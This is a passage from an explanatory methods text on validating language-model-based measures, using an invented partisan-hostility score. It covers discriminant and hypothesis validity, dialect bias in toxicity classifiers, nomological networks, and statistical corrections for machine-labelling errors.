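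A more informative test would keep signs of gratitude out of the nuisance features. Researchers could label comments by subject, such as sport or cooking, and check whether the score still depends on it. They could also compare sincere and sarcastic comments that all contain "thanks". For the hostility score, the team should not count "traitor" as a topic word just because it is common in posts about politics. It should also calculate how well the same features predict the coders' ratings. If topic predicts the score much better than it predicts the ratings, that is a sign of contamination.

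Such tests are still uncommon, and none of the 17 papers that Li and colleagues reviewed fully demonstrated discriminant validity.

### Toxicity scores and African American English

In a well-known failure of this kind, software meant to rate the toxicity of text also reacted to African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity tool from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

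Sap and colleagues examined two large sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one set and at about 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each set. The table shows the results for the first.

| Tweets | Accuracy | Other tweets wrongly called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
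| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets, yet it wrongly labelled nearly half of the inoffensive ones offensive. This was possible only because crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test data offensive, so calling an AAE tweet offensive usually matched the human label. Judged only by its agreement with those labels, the classifier would have seemed to work especially well for AAE.

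The labels themselves were doubtful. Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether anyone could find each of 1,351 tweets offensive. The average for AAE tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect. The labels therefore depended on more than the text, though 0.44 isn't necessarily the correct figure, since some workers may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, while the raters' race made no difference.

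Sap and colleagues also applied the classifiers to other tweets and found that AAE tweets were more than twice as likely to be classed as offensive or abusive. They treated this as bias by explicitly assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. Testing with pairs of sentences that have the same meaning doesn't require this assumption, because the construct stays the same while the dialect changes.

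*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained classifiers to rely less on signs of dialect, even when their training labels were biased. But dialect and offence can be hard to separate. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) discusses a variant of the n-word that African Americans typically use innocuously. A classifier that always treats the word as hateful penalises them, but one that always ignores it may miss abuse by others.

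Later studies found that the problem persisted beyond the early classifiers. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six methods on tweets, YouTube data and transcribed interviews. Most were still biased against AAE expressions after controls for grammar, types of words and meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score possible chatbot answers during training. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower on average for AAE texts, and they often gave higher scores to versions in mainstream English.

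Recent language models can take more context into account. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested models on simulated posts that varied in their use of slurs and in the user's apparent identity. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 human participants. Biases related to particular words and demographic groups remained, especially in smaller models.

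Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are a harder test. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems agreed poorly with the majority of these judges, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where only one system agreed with the judges more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.04).

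These results need some caution because the study covers only slurs, a small part of any dialect, and most of the models were at least two years old. One of the weakest systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Members of a community also disagree about reclaimed words, so even a good system would not match the majority every time.

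Instructions about reclaimed language can improve a system's results without making it much better at recognising such language. When Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's instructions to allow reclaimed slurs, its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general fall, which also raises the risk of missing real abuse.

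The invented team can guard against the same mistake with two comparisons. It asks people who speak both AAE and mainstream English to write pairs of posts with the same meaning, one in each dialect. Some pairs are hostile and others are friendly. The two posts in each pair should get about the same hostility score. Within each dialect, the hostile posts should score well above the friendly ones, since a measure that gave every post a 10 would pass the first comparison.

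## Testing hypothesis validity

The last expectation on the invented team's list is that people who identify strongly with a party will, on average, write posts with higher hostility scores than people who identify with it weakly. Checking this tests *hypothesis validity*, which is how well the scores agree with well-supported hypotheses about the construct. If surveys and experiments have repeatedly linked strong party identification to hostility towards the other side, but the team's scores show no such link, the scores are the first thing to suspect, because the hypothesis has much more evidence behind it.

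Tests of hypothesis validity and predictive validity can look much the same. Jacobs and Wallach's example, that people of higher socioeconomic status are more likely to appear in the *New York Times*, could be used to test either. The distinction matters less than how well established the claim is. If twenty studies with different measures of status had found the link and a new measure did not, the new measure would be suspect. But if nobody had ever checked, the claim about newspapers could easily be wrong instead.

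### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl gave this kind of test its theoretical basis. In their view, explaining what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a *nomological network*. A law may be exact or statistical, and it may connect two observable quantities, two constructs, or a construct and an observable quantity. Some of the laws must involve observable quantities, or no observation could count against the theory.

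A small invented network for partisan hostility might contain three laws:

- People who identify strongly with a party feel more hostile towards the other party's supporters.
- People who feel more hostile write more insults about those supporters.
- Posts with such insults attract more user reports.

The claim that the hostility score measures hostility adds a fourth link, between the construct and the score. Together with the first two laws, this claim predicts that strong identifiers will write posts with higher scores, which the team can check.

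People who accept different theories of a concept will disagree about what the evidence shows. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another who includes repressed hostile reactions. The same results could convince the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. A team that measures hostility therefore has to publish its theory of hostility along with its scores.

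Cronbach and Meehl's best example of a network in use is the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Psychologists built the scale using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among Broadway actors. High-school students rated least responsible by their classmates scored more than a standard deviation above those rated most responsible. No short description of behaviour covers both the hunters and the actors, but Cronbach and Meehl thought any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed all of these results.

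That assurance is weak evidence, because almost any pattern seems natural once people know about it. The hunters provide better evidence. When asked to predict which scales would be high in such a group, experts on the questionnaire always named this scale, one other scale or both. But a prediction that allows either of two scales is easier to get right than one that names a single scale.

Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different things than to successful predictions about similar ones. If the invented score predicted user reports, blocked accounts and written complaints, profanity could explain all three. It would be much harder to find a rival explanation for results that also included party identification, an experiment and a natural disaster.

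### Assuming the hypothesis and judging the measure

Researchers normally trust their measures and use them to test a hypothesis. Adcock and Collier instead take a causal hypothesis as given and use it to judge the measure. They see little need for this test when a measure has already done poorly on other checks, such as a check of its content. The test is most useful for distinguishing between measures that have done well so far, because two measures can agree closely and still lead to different conclusions about causes.

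Adcock and Collier cite work by Zachary Elkins on the "democratic peace", the hypothesis that democracies are as prone to conflict as other countries but do not fight one another. Some researchers score democracy by degrees, while others divide countries into democracies and non-democracies. Although the two approaches agree closely, Elkins found strong support for the hypothesis with a graded measure and no statistically significant support with a two-category one. Adcock and Collier count this in favour of the graded measure, because the result fits what researchers already accept.

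The result is less decisive than it looks because dividing cases into two categories discards information, which makes any real effect harder to detect. For example, splitting a normally distributed variable at the median lowers its correlations with other variables by about 20%. The two-category measure might therefore have missed significance even if it had put every country in the right category. A fairer test would compare the two estimated effects and their uncertainty. Still, a measure that discards useful information is a poor choice for studying causes, whatever the reason it failed.

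The same reasoning works without statistics. The historian Perry Anderson classified Japan's political and economic system from about the fourteenth century as feudal, like medieval Europe's. In support, he pointed out that Japan's economy later developed as his theory predicts for societies with a feudal past. But because the evidence comes from only one country, many other features of Japan could explain this development.

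Political scientists often lack a hypothesis secure enough to test a measure against. Adcock and Collier reply that a tentative hypothesis, though too weak to justify rejecting a measure, can still help researchers choose between two measures of the same concept. They also point out that the hypothesis does not have to be beyond question, because researchers can rely on it while they examine the measure and examine the hypothesis itself later.

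### Choosing hypotheses and stating predictions

The evidence for a hypothesis should come from instruments unlike the one under test. If everyone who linked party identification to hostility had used a language model to rate posts, the same fault could have produced the earlier results and would produce the new one too. Surveys and experiments are safer sources. Researchers must also measure the other variable in the hypothesis well, because a good hostility score could fail the test if users answer questions about their party carelessly.

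The team then writes down the direction and size of the effect it expects. *On Nomological Validity and Auxiliary Assumptions*, a set of guidelines for testing theories of health behaviour, recommends giving a range of plausible sizes. Otherwise researchers with a large sample may treat a trivially small effect as important because it is statistically significant. The paper also recommends listing the conditions that could strengthen, weaken or remove the effect, and labelling any exploratory predictions in advance.

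Suppose earlier research puts strong identifiers half a standard deviation above weak identifiers in hostility. Random error in the score makes this difference look smaller, by a factor equal to the square root of the reliability. With the invented reliability of 0.80, the team should expect about

0.5 × √0.80 ≈ 0.45

standard deviations. It might predict a difference between 0.3 and 0.6. The same reasoning helps to explain why Jacobs and Wallach doubt that wildly varying ratings of teachers would support many hypotheses about good teaching. If a true correlation is 0.30, scores with a reliability of 0.50 will show only about 0.21.

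#### Known groups

Comparing groups that should differ in the construct is often called a *known-groups* test. A difference between the groups that is larger than predicted counts against the measure as much as one that is smaller. For example, Cronbach and Meehl expected a scale of attitudes towards the church to separate members from non-attenders only roughly.

The expected overlap can be large. If strong identifiers average half a standard deviation higher than weak identifiers, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a random post by a strong identifier will outscore a random post by a weak one only about 64% of the time. A rate of 98% would mean a gap of about three standard deviations. The team should then suspect that the model gives high scores to phrases such as "proud lifelong member", which reveal the author's party loyalty without expressing hostility.

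#### Experiments

Groups that differ in hostility usually differ in other ways too, such as age or interest in politics. An experiment avoids this problem because researchers change the construct themselves. The hypothetical team could randomly assign volunteers to read an insulting message from a supporter of the other party, a polite message from the same person, or a sad story about an illness. Everyone would then write a post on the same political subject. The insulting message should raise the hostility score compared with the polite one, and the sad story should not.

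Cronbach and Meehl describe an early example. Porteus found that brain surgery patients did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze better measured the ability to plan. The argument assumes that the surgery damaged their planning. If it also damaged their patience or sense of space, that could explain the lower maze scores instead.

Another of their examples distinguishes a change in the construct from a change in the score alone. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test results, the higher results support the test's validity, but if it improves only the results, the test is measuring practice at taking tests. Similarly, users might learn to avoid the words that a platform punishes, which would lower their hostility scores. The team should conclude that hostility has fallen only if trained readers also find the posts less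 contemptuous.

#### Predictions of no effect

Some predictions should be that two measures will not correlate. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a proposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that requires some creativity, squaring that correlation gives a rough lower limit of 36% for the share that does reflect creativity. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because both tasks might also require something else, such as patience.

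Testing a prediction of no effect takes a lot of data, because a small study can miss a real change. The team should therefore decide beforehand what counts as no meaningful change, for example less than 2 points on the 100-point scale. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20. With 200 posts from before an event and 200 from after it, the 95% interval for the change extends about 3.9 points either way, which is too wide to rule out a meaningful rise. With 2,000 posts in each period, it extends about 1.2 points.

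### How much a result should change the team's mind

A confirmed prediction is worth little if a rival reading of the score makes the same prediction. The invented team's main rival reading is that the score measures general negativity. It starts from even odds between "the score measures hostility" and "the score measures negativity". For each possible result, it estimates the probability under each reading, p_H and p_N. Its belief in the hostility reading after seeing the result should then be

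p_H / (p_H + p_N)

The team considers two predictions. The first is that strong identifiers will score higher. This is likely if the score measures hostility, but also fairly likely if it measures negativity, because people who care a lot about politics often write gloomy posts about it. The second is that scores will not rise after a natural disaster. Suppose surveys taken around earlier disasters found no increase in hostility between parties. Posts would still become sadder and more frightened, so a measure of negativity should rise.

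| Invented result | Probability if the score measures hostility | Probability if it measures negativity | Belief in the hostility reading, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong identifiers score higher | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Scores do not rise after a disaster | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| Scores rise after a disaster | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Confirming the first prediction would barely change the team's mind. It would take about seven such results to provide as much evidence as one confirmed disaster prediction, and they would have to be independent, which similar tests seldom are. The disaster test is more informative because the two readings predict different outcomes.

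In the invented case, the scores rise after the disaster, which lowers belief in the hostility reading from 0.50 to 0.18. It doesn't fall to zero, because some users may have blamed the other party's supporters for the damage.

These probabilities are judgements, so the team should check how much the result depends on them. If it thought a good hostility measure had a 0.4 probability of rising after a disaster, instead of 0.2, its belief that the measure captures hostility would fall only to 0.31. That is noticeably higher than the result with 0.2, but the negativity reading would still be more likely.

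The calculation also assumes that one of the two readings is right. The score could instead measure a mixture of hostility and negativity. The team's earlier results suggest this, since the score still agreed with the coders' hostility ratings after allowing for negativity. If the team starts by giving each of the three readings a probability of one third, and a mixed measure has a 0.8 probability of rising after a disaster, the result changes the probabilities to 0.11 for hostility, 0.47 for negativity and 0.42 for a mixture.

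The disaster result is therefore evidence that the measure does not capture hostility alone, but it does little to show whether the measure captures both hostility and negativity or only negativity. To find out, the team needs posts that are hostile but cheerful, such as those in which supporters of a winning party gloat after an election. A measure of negativity alone would score these posts as low as other cheerful posts, while a mixed measure would score them higher.

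### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction badly. Which explanation is most plausible depends on the existing evidence for each. If a great deal of varied evidence supports the theory, researchers should attribute the failure to the test. If the test is better supported than the theory, they may be right to change the theory. Often neither is well supported, and the failure shows only that the test, the theory, or the study is flawed.

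The definition can also be at fault. Survey research may define hostility as private dislike of the other party, while the invented score rates the contempt people express in posts. After a disaster, people can dislike the other party as much as before but say so more openly. The survey result and the rise in scores would then both be correct.

A second instrument helps locate the fault. The team removes dates and references to the disaster, where possible, from a mixed sample of posts written before and after it, then gives the sample to trained coders.

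| What the coders find | Most likely fault | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility did not rise | The instrument mistakes gloom for hostility | Change the prompt and test it on a different disaster |
| Contempt for the other party's supporters rose | The hypothesis is wrong, or holds only for some disasters | Look for the conditions under which it holds |
| Coders cannot agree on posts that blame "everyone who voted for this governor" | The definition is unclear | Add a rule, then score and code the posts again |

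The coders could make the same mistake as the model, so their agreement with it would not prove the model right. The team can also check whether negativity increased enough to explain the rise in the score. In the invented figures given earlier, a post that is one standard deviation more negative scores about 0.4 standard deviations higher, even if it is no more hostile. If the disaster raised average negativity by half a standard deviation, the score should have risen by about 0.2 standard deviations. A much larger rise would need another explanation, such as a change in who was posting.

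Eichstaedt and colleagues' study of tweets and heart disease shows how hard this diagnosis is with real data. Across all counties, angry words in tweets were associated with more deaths from heart disease, as the hypothesis predicted, but Brown and Coyne found correlations of 0.24 in the north and −0.02 in the south. With roughly 670 counties in each half, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance if the counties were independent. But neighbouring counties resemble each other, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than this suggests.

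The southern result has several possible explanations. Angry words may be more playful in southern tweets, which would be a fault in the instrument. The hypothesis may be true of individuals but not of counties, since most people who die of heart disease are older than most people who tweet. Or doctors in the two regions may record causes of death differently, which would be a fault in the study. Coders could test the first explanation by checking how often the same words express real anger in tweets from each region. If the rate were the same in both, the word list would be a less likely cause.

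Cronbach and Meehl write that one contrary finding from sound research is enough to destroy a whole theoretical structure, though parts of it may be worth saving. This is too strict when predictions are only probable. A good measure with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests will fail at least one about 74% of the time. A single failure is a reason to find out what went wrong, and it is stronger evidence of a problem when the prediction was nearly certain.

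A revised measure has to be tested on new data. If the team rewrites its prompt until the scores no longer rise after this disaster, the prompt may fit only this disaster. Cronbach and Meehl apply the same rule to theories. For example, researchers who respond to a failure by dividing anxiety into several types have to test the revised theory on observations they did not use to devise it.

### Circular tests

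A researcher who assumes a hypothesis to validate a measure can't then use the measure to test that hypothesis. If the hypothetical team accepts its score partly because strong identifiers score higher, it can't report this difference as a finding. Adcock and Collier recommend using different hypotheses for validation and for later research.

A prompted language model can introduce a less obvious kind of circularity. The model has probably learned from its training text that strong partisans tend to be hostile, so it may give a post a higher hostility score just because the author mentions years of campaigning. The team's hypothesis would then appear to be confirmed even if the posts were friendly. The team can test for this by adding such a remark to some posts and scoring them again. If the scores rise, the team should remove signs of party loyalty from the posts before comparing the groups.

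*Measuring the menu, not the food* criticizes the kind of research that Cronbach and Meehl inspired more broadly, arguing that some relations between constructs hold simply because the words are related in meaning. A supposed nomological network may therefore partly be a network of word meanings. For example, people who agree with "I despise the other party's supporters" will probably disagree with "I respect the other party's supporters". Anyone who understands the two sentences could predict this correlation, so it reveals little about the psychology of hostility.

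Shared meaning between two variables is a serious problem when both come from questionnaires, or when one language model rates both. It is less serious when one of them is a behavior. The meaning of the word "hostile" doesn't determine whether a person will refuse to work with a supporter of the other party, or what effect a disaster will have. Shared meaning can be useful evidence that two questions concern the same construct, but researchers shouldn't count it as a successful prediction about the world.

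### Selective reporting

Researchers can make a poor measure look good by reporting only its successes. If a team tests 20 independent predictions using random numbers as the score, with a 5% false positive rate for each test, it has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. Researchers should publish their predictions before they see the results, then report the result of each one.

Cronbach and Meehl want test developers to report negative results from proper studies of a published test, as a warning to people who might use it. But when a specific fault in the study could explain a failure, they advise repeating the study properly and making no report in the meantime. That advice now looks risky, because nearly every study has some fault and researchers have more reason to look for one after a disappointing result than after a success. It would be safer to report the first result,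 describe the fault and then repeat the study.

Psychologists rarely test measures this thoroughly. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that the term construct validity is widely used, but few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify it with nomological networks. As a result, the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Validity as a causal claim

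Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden objected in *The concept of validity* (2004) that this approach concentrates on the wrong thing. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. For example, a mercury thermometer is valid because temperature makes mercury expand. On this view, a score that fitted every law in a network would still be an invalid measure of hostility if hostility had no effect on it.

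*Primacy of theory?* (Ramminger and Jacobs, 2024) sets out several of Borsboom and colleagues' arguments against basing validity on correlations. If a measure only had to fit a network of correlations to be valid, a test could be a valid measure of attitudes even if attitudes did not exist, which Borsboom and colleagues find inconceivable. Absurdly, two different constructs that always rise and fall together would also count as the same construct. And if someone measures a set of rods that are all the same length, the readings do not vary and so correlate with nothing, even though the metre stick still measures length.

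Borsboom and colleagues therefore want a theory of how the attribute produces the response. Ramminger and Jacobs give the example of a question meant to measure conscientiousness. Conscientious people might read it carefully, notice that it is ambiguous and answer differently from people who skim it. Researchers could test this theory of how people answer with another known-groups test, comparing occupations that should differ in conscientiousness, such as air traffic controllers and graphic designers.

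Researchers can test part of the causal question unusually easily with a language model. They can add a contemptuous remark to a post, leave the rest alone and see whether the score changes. They can't adjust a person's conscientiousness so precisely. If the score does change, contempt in the text affects it, as the hypothetical team's definition requires. If the team wanted to measure what authors feel, it would also need to know how feelings affect what people write, since some users exaggerate their contempt in front of an audience and others hide it.

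Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *Valid for What?* that the causal definition doesn't specify how strong the causal link between the attribute and the test results must be. If every variation in the attribute must change the results, and nothing else may affect them, then even the best intelligence test is invalid. It has a limited number of questions, so it misses small differences in intelligence, and motivation and mood also affect the results.

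If a measure is valid whenever some variations in the attribute cause some variations in the results, far too many measures count as valid. A good measure of anything the attribute causes, even indirectly, would be a valid measure of the attribute itself. For example, the cost of care would be a valid measure of how ill patients are, because illness causes spending, even though hospitals that relied on cost overlooked many sick Black patients.

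Larroulet Philippi concludes that no fixed standard between these extremes will work either, because different research purposes require different properties from an instrument. A defender of the causal view could answer that the loose standard only establishes whether an instrument measures the attribute at all, and that researchers should judge separately whether it does so well enough. This keeps the definition simple, but anyone who wants to use the scores then needs the separate judgement.

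Part of the dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. Larroulet Philippi compares the difference between *validity* and *validation* to that between a true belief and a justified one. Borsboom and colleagues say what must be true for a score to measure hostility, while Cronbach and Meehl describe how people could gain good reason to believe that it does. Someone who accepts the causal definition still needs evidence that hostility affects the scores, and a sharp hypothesis test can provide some.

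The condition that the attribute must exist raises the question of whether the construct itself is legitimate. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (Stone, 2019) distinguishes this from whether a measure captures the construct. If contempt for the other party's supporters, a wish to avoid them and a wish to harm them turned out to have different causes and effects, the problem might be the idea of a single "partisan hostility", which a better prompt would not fix.

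Borgstede and Eggert think psychologists should start from a formal theory instead of trying to match scores to everyday concepts, which they consider too poorly defined to measure. Physicists can measure mass with a beam scale because Newton's second law specifies how the procedure relates to mass. By that standard, hardly any social construct can be measured at present. This is a fair warning about how little theory supports most scores, but platforms have to deal with abusive posts before such a theory exists.

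A more modest proposal is to keep testing predictions but also ask which account best explains all the results. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* rejects as outmoded the idea that theories are nomological networks, and suggests treating them as sets of ideas that explain things coherently. In the invented case, the account that the score measures only hostility doesn't explain why scores rose after the disaster, and the account that it measures only negativity doesn't explain why it agrees with the coders among equally negative posts. The account that it measures a mixture of the two explains both results.

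## Judging the evidence as a whole for a given use

The invented team's hostility score agrees fairly well with trained coders' ratings, but it also rises when posts become gloomier. Anyone who wants to use the score must weigh all the results together, and the conclusion will differ from one use to another.

The judgment will also be a matter of degree. Psychologists often write that a measure has demonstrated validity, as if it were either valid or not. Schimmack contrasts this habit with Cronbach and Meehl's advice to "state as definitely as possible the degree of validity". One way to do that is to estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from the construct.

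The invented score correlates at 0.60 with the coders' average ratings. Correcting for the coders' random errors gives 0.60/√0.70 ≈ 0.72. The score's own errors are left in because they affect anyone who uses it. Squaring this corrected correlation shows that the score shares about 51% of its variance with the hostility that coders see. Schimmack reports that rating scales in psychology typically have 30–50% valid variance, and doubts that measures below 30% are of much practical use.

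The score passes that test easily, but hostile posts also tend to be negative. The share of its variance that goes with hostility over and above negativity is only

(0.72 − 0.69 × 0.63)² / (1 − 0.63²) ≈ 0.14

Here 0.69 is the score's correlation with negativity, corrected for errors in the negativity score, and 0.63 is the corrected correlation between hostility and negativity. The 51% is relevant to a claim about nasty posts in general, but a claim about hostility as distinct from negativity has to be based on the 14%.

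Both figures assume that the coders' shared judgments measure hostility. Schimmack recommends using at least three independent methods, because the correlation between two measures doesn't determine how valid each one is. If two measures correlate at 0.40, each could have 40% valid variance, or one could have 100% and the other 16%.

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another, so Wallach and colleagues want researchers to examine validity again each time. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of hostile posts and 5% of all others. In a forum where 20% of posts are hostile, 80% of the flagged posts are hostile. In a forum where only 1% of posts are hostile, 14% of the flagged posts are, even though the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of post. Its accuracy may also change, for example because the second forum has its own insults.

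### Three uses of the hostility score

The table collects the invented results so far.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Reliability of 0.80 | Scores are fairly stable, though single posts can still move a good deal |
| Agreement with trained coders | 0.60, or 0.80 after correction | The score captures much of what coders see as hostility |
| Prediction of user reports | 0.45, or 0.18 with profanity controlled | Profanity may explain much of the link |
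| Separation from negativity | Corrected correlation of 0.77 for the score, 0.63 for the coders' ratings | Negativity probably raises the score by itself |
| No rise after a natural disaster | Scores rose | The score probably responds to gloom |
| Finding hostile posts with a cut-off | 82% of hostile posts are above it, but only 41% of the posts above it are hostile | The score narrows the search but makes many mistakes |
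| Equal scores for equivalent posts in different dialects | No result yet | Nobody knows whether the score treats dialects alike |

Suppose a newspaper wants to report whether political posts have become nastier over the past year. The evidence supports this use fairly well, because random errors mostly cancel in an average. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 2,000 independent posts has a standard error of about 0.45. The newspaper has to keep the model, the prompt and its sampling method the same all year. It should also describe the result as a change in tone, since a rise in the average score could come from hostility, gloom or both.

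A political scientist who wants to show that one town's posts are more hostile than another's has much weaker support. If the two towns' posts are equally hostile but the first town's are half a standard deviation more negative, its average score will be about 0.2 standard deviations higher, or roughly 4 points. The team had considered 2 points enough to matter. The comparison is easier to defend when the two towns' posts are equally negative, because the score still has a corrected correlation of about 0.64 with the coders' ratings when negativity is held constant.

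The evidence does not support automatic removal of individual posts. Of the 10,000 posts above the cut-off, about 5,900 are not hostile according to the coders. A higher cut-off would probably remove fewer harmless posts but miss more hostile ones. Errors also don't cancel out for a single post. With a reliability of 0.80, the typical error is 20 × √0.20 ≈ 9 points, so rewording the prompt could change whether a post near the cut-off stays up. The lack of a dialect test matters much more here than for the newspaper, because a platform could remove people's posts because of their dialect.

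The same figures look good if moderators read the posts before deciding. They would find about 4,100 hostile posts among the 10,000 above the cut-off, compared with about 500 among 10,000 chosen at random.

### How labelling errors produce false findings

Researchers often turn scores into labels and then compare groups. Suppose that 20% of posts are hostile in each of two equally large groups, A and B. A classifier catches the same share of hostile posts in both groups but mislabels more non-hostile posts as hostile in Group B.

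| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are hostile | 20% | 20% |
| Hostile posts that the classifier flags | 80% | 80% |
| Other posts that the classifier flags | 5% | 15% |
| Posts that the classifier reports as hostile | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

The reported rate for Group B is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.28. Group A's rate is right only because the number of harmless posts the classifier flags happens to equal the number of hostile posts it misses. Overall accuracy is 88%, which many researchers would accept, yet the classifier has created a gap of 8 percentage points. With 1,000 posts in each group, the gap would almost certainly be statistically significant, and collecting more posts would only make it look more certain.

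Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that such bias can be substantial even when accuracy is above 90%. The bias depends on whether the errors are related to the other variables in the analysis. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, add that errors of this kind can exaggerate or reverse a relationship as well as weaken it.

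If the team knows the error rates, it can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20 for Group A and (0.28 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) = 0.20 for Group B, so the gap between them disappears.

The team has to estimate error rates separately for each group. If it used the average false-positive rate of 10% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 14% and 26%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 11.

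### Correcting results with human labels

The team would have to estimate the error rates from posts that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating them. The team labels a random sample of posts, finds how far the classifier's rate is from the coders' rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the classifier's rate for all posts:

estimate = classifier's rate, all posts − (classifier's rate − coders' rate, labelled sample)

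If the classifier flags 27% of the labelled sample as hostile and the coders label 19% hostile, the classifier's figure is 8 points too high. If it flags 28% of all posts, the corrected estimate is therefore 28 − 8 = 20%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two corrections and proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. They also examined a tuned version, which gives the classifier less influence when it is less informative. Applying their formulas to the invented groups, with 200 labelled posts in each and a very large number of unlabelled ones, gives these 95% margins of error:

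| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coders' labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Correction from estimated error rates | ±4.9 points | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 points | ±5.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.7 points | ±4.5 points |

In Group B, correcting the estimate with the classifier's error rates is worse than ignoring the classifier, and basic prediction-powered inference is hardly better than ignoring it. The tuned version does only as well as about 300 human labels would, so unlimited machine labels help about as much as 100 extra human labels would.

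*Design-based supervised learning* corrects regressions and similar analyses, such as a study of what makes posts hostile. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, set out how it works. Researchers choose posts for human labelling with known probabilities. They use the labelled posts to train a second model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other variables, and they never train it on the post it is predicting. Each labelled post then gets a corrected value:

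corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of labelling

Unlabelled posts keep their predictions. Suppose the team labels one post in ten, and the model predicts 0.7 for a harmless post, on a scale where 1 means hostile and 0 means harmless. If that post is labelled, its corrected value is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.3, which is meaningless as a description of one post. But for each such labelled post, an average of nine similar posts are unlabelled and keep the value 0.7, so the average of all ten is 0, the correct value for harmless posts. The regression then uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

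Neither method requires assumptions about the language model's errors. Both need a random sample drawn with known probabilities and treat the human labels as correct.

### How labelling choices change findings

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 language models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, first with the human labels and then with the machine labels. Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about half, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random.

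High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Mistakes were most common for results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

A dishonest researcher could get false results far more often by choosing the model and prompt that produce them. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to commit to a model and prompt in advance and to report every combination they try.

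These figures come from models that are now old, with GPT-4o among the best, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The study also counted a conclusion as wrong if a result crossed the significance threshold, so a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 could count as an error even when the estimated effect barely changed. That explains some of the errors near the threshold, but not the reversals.

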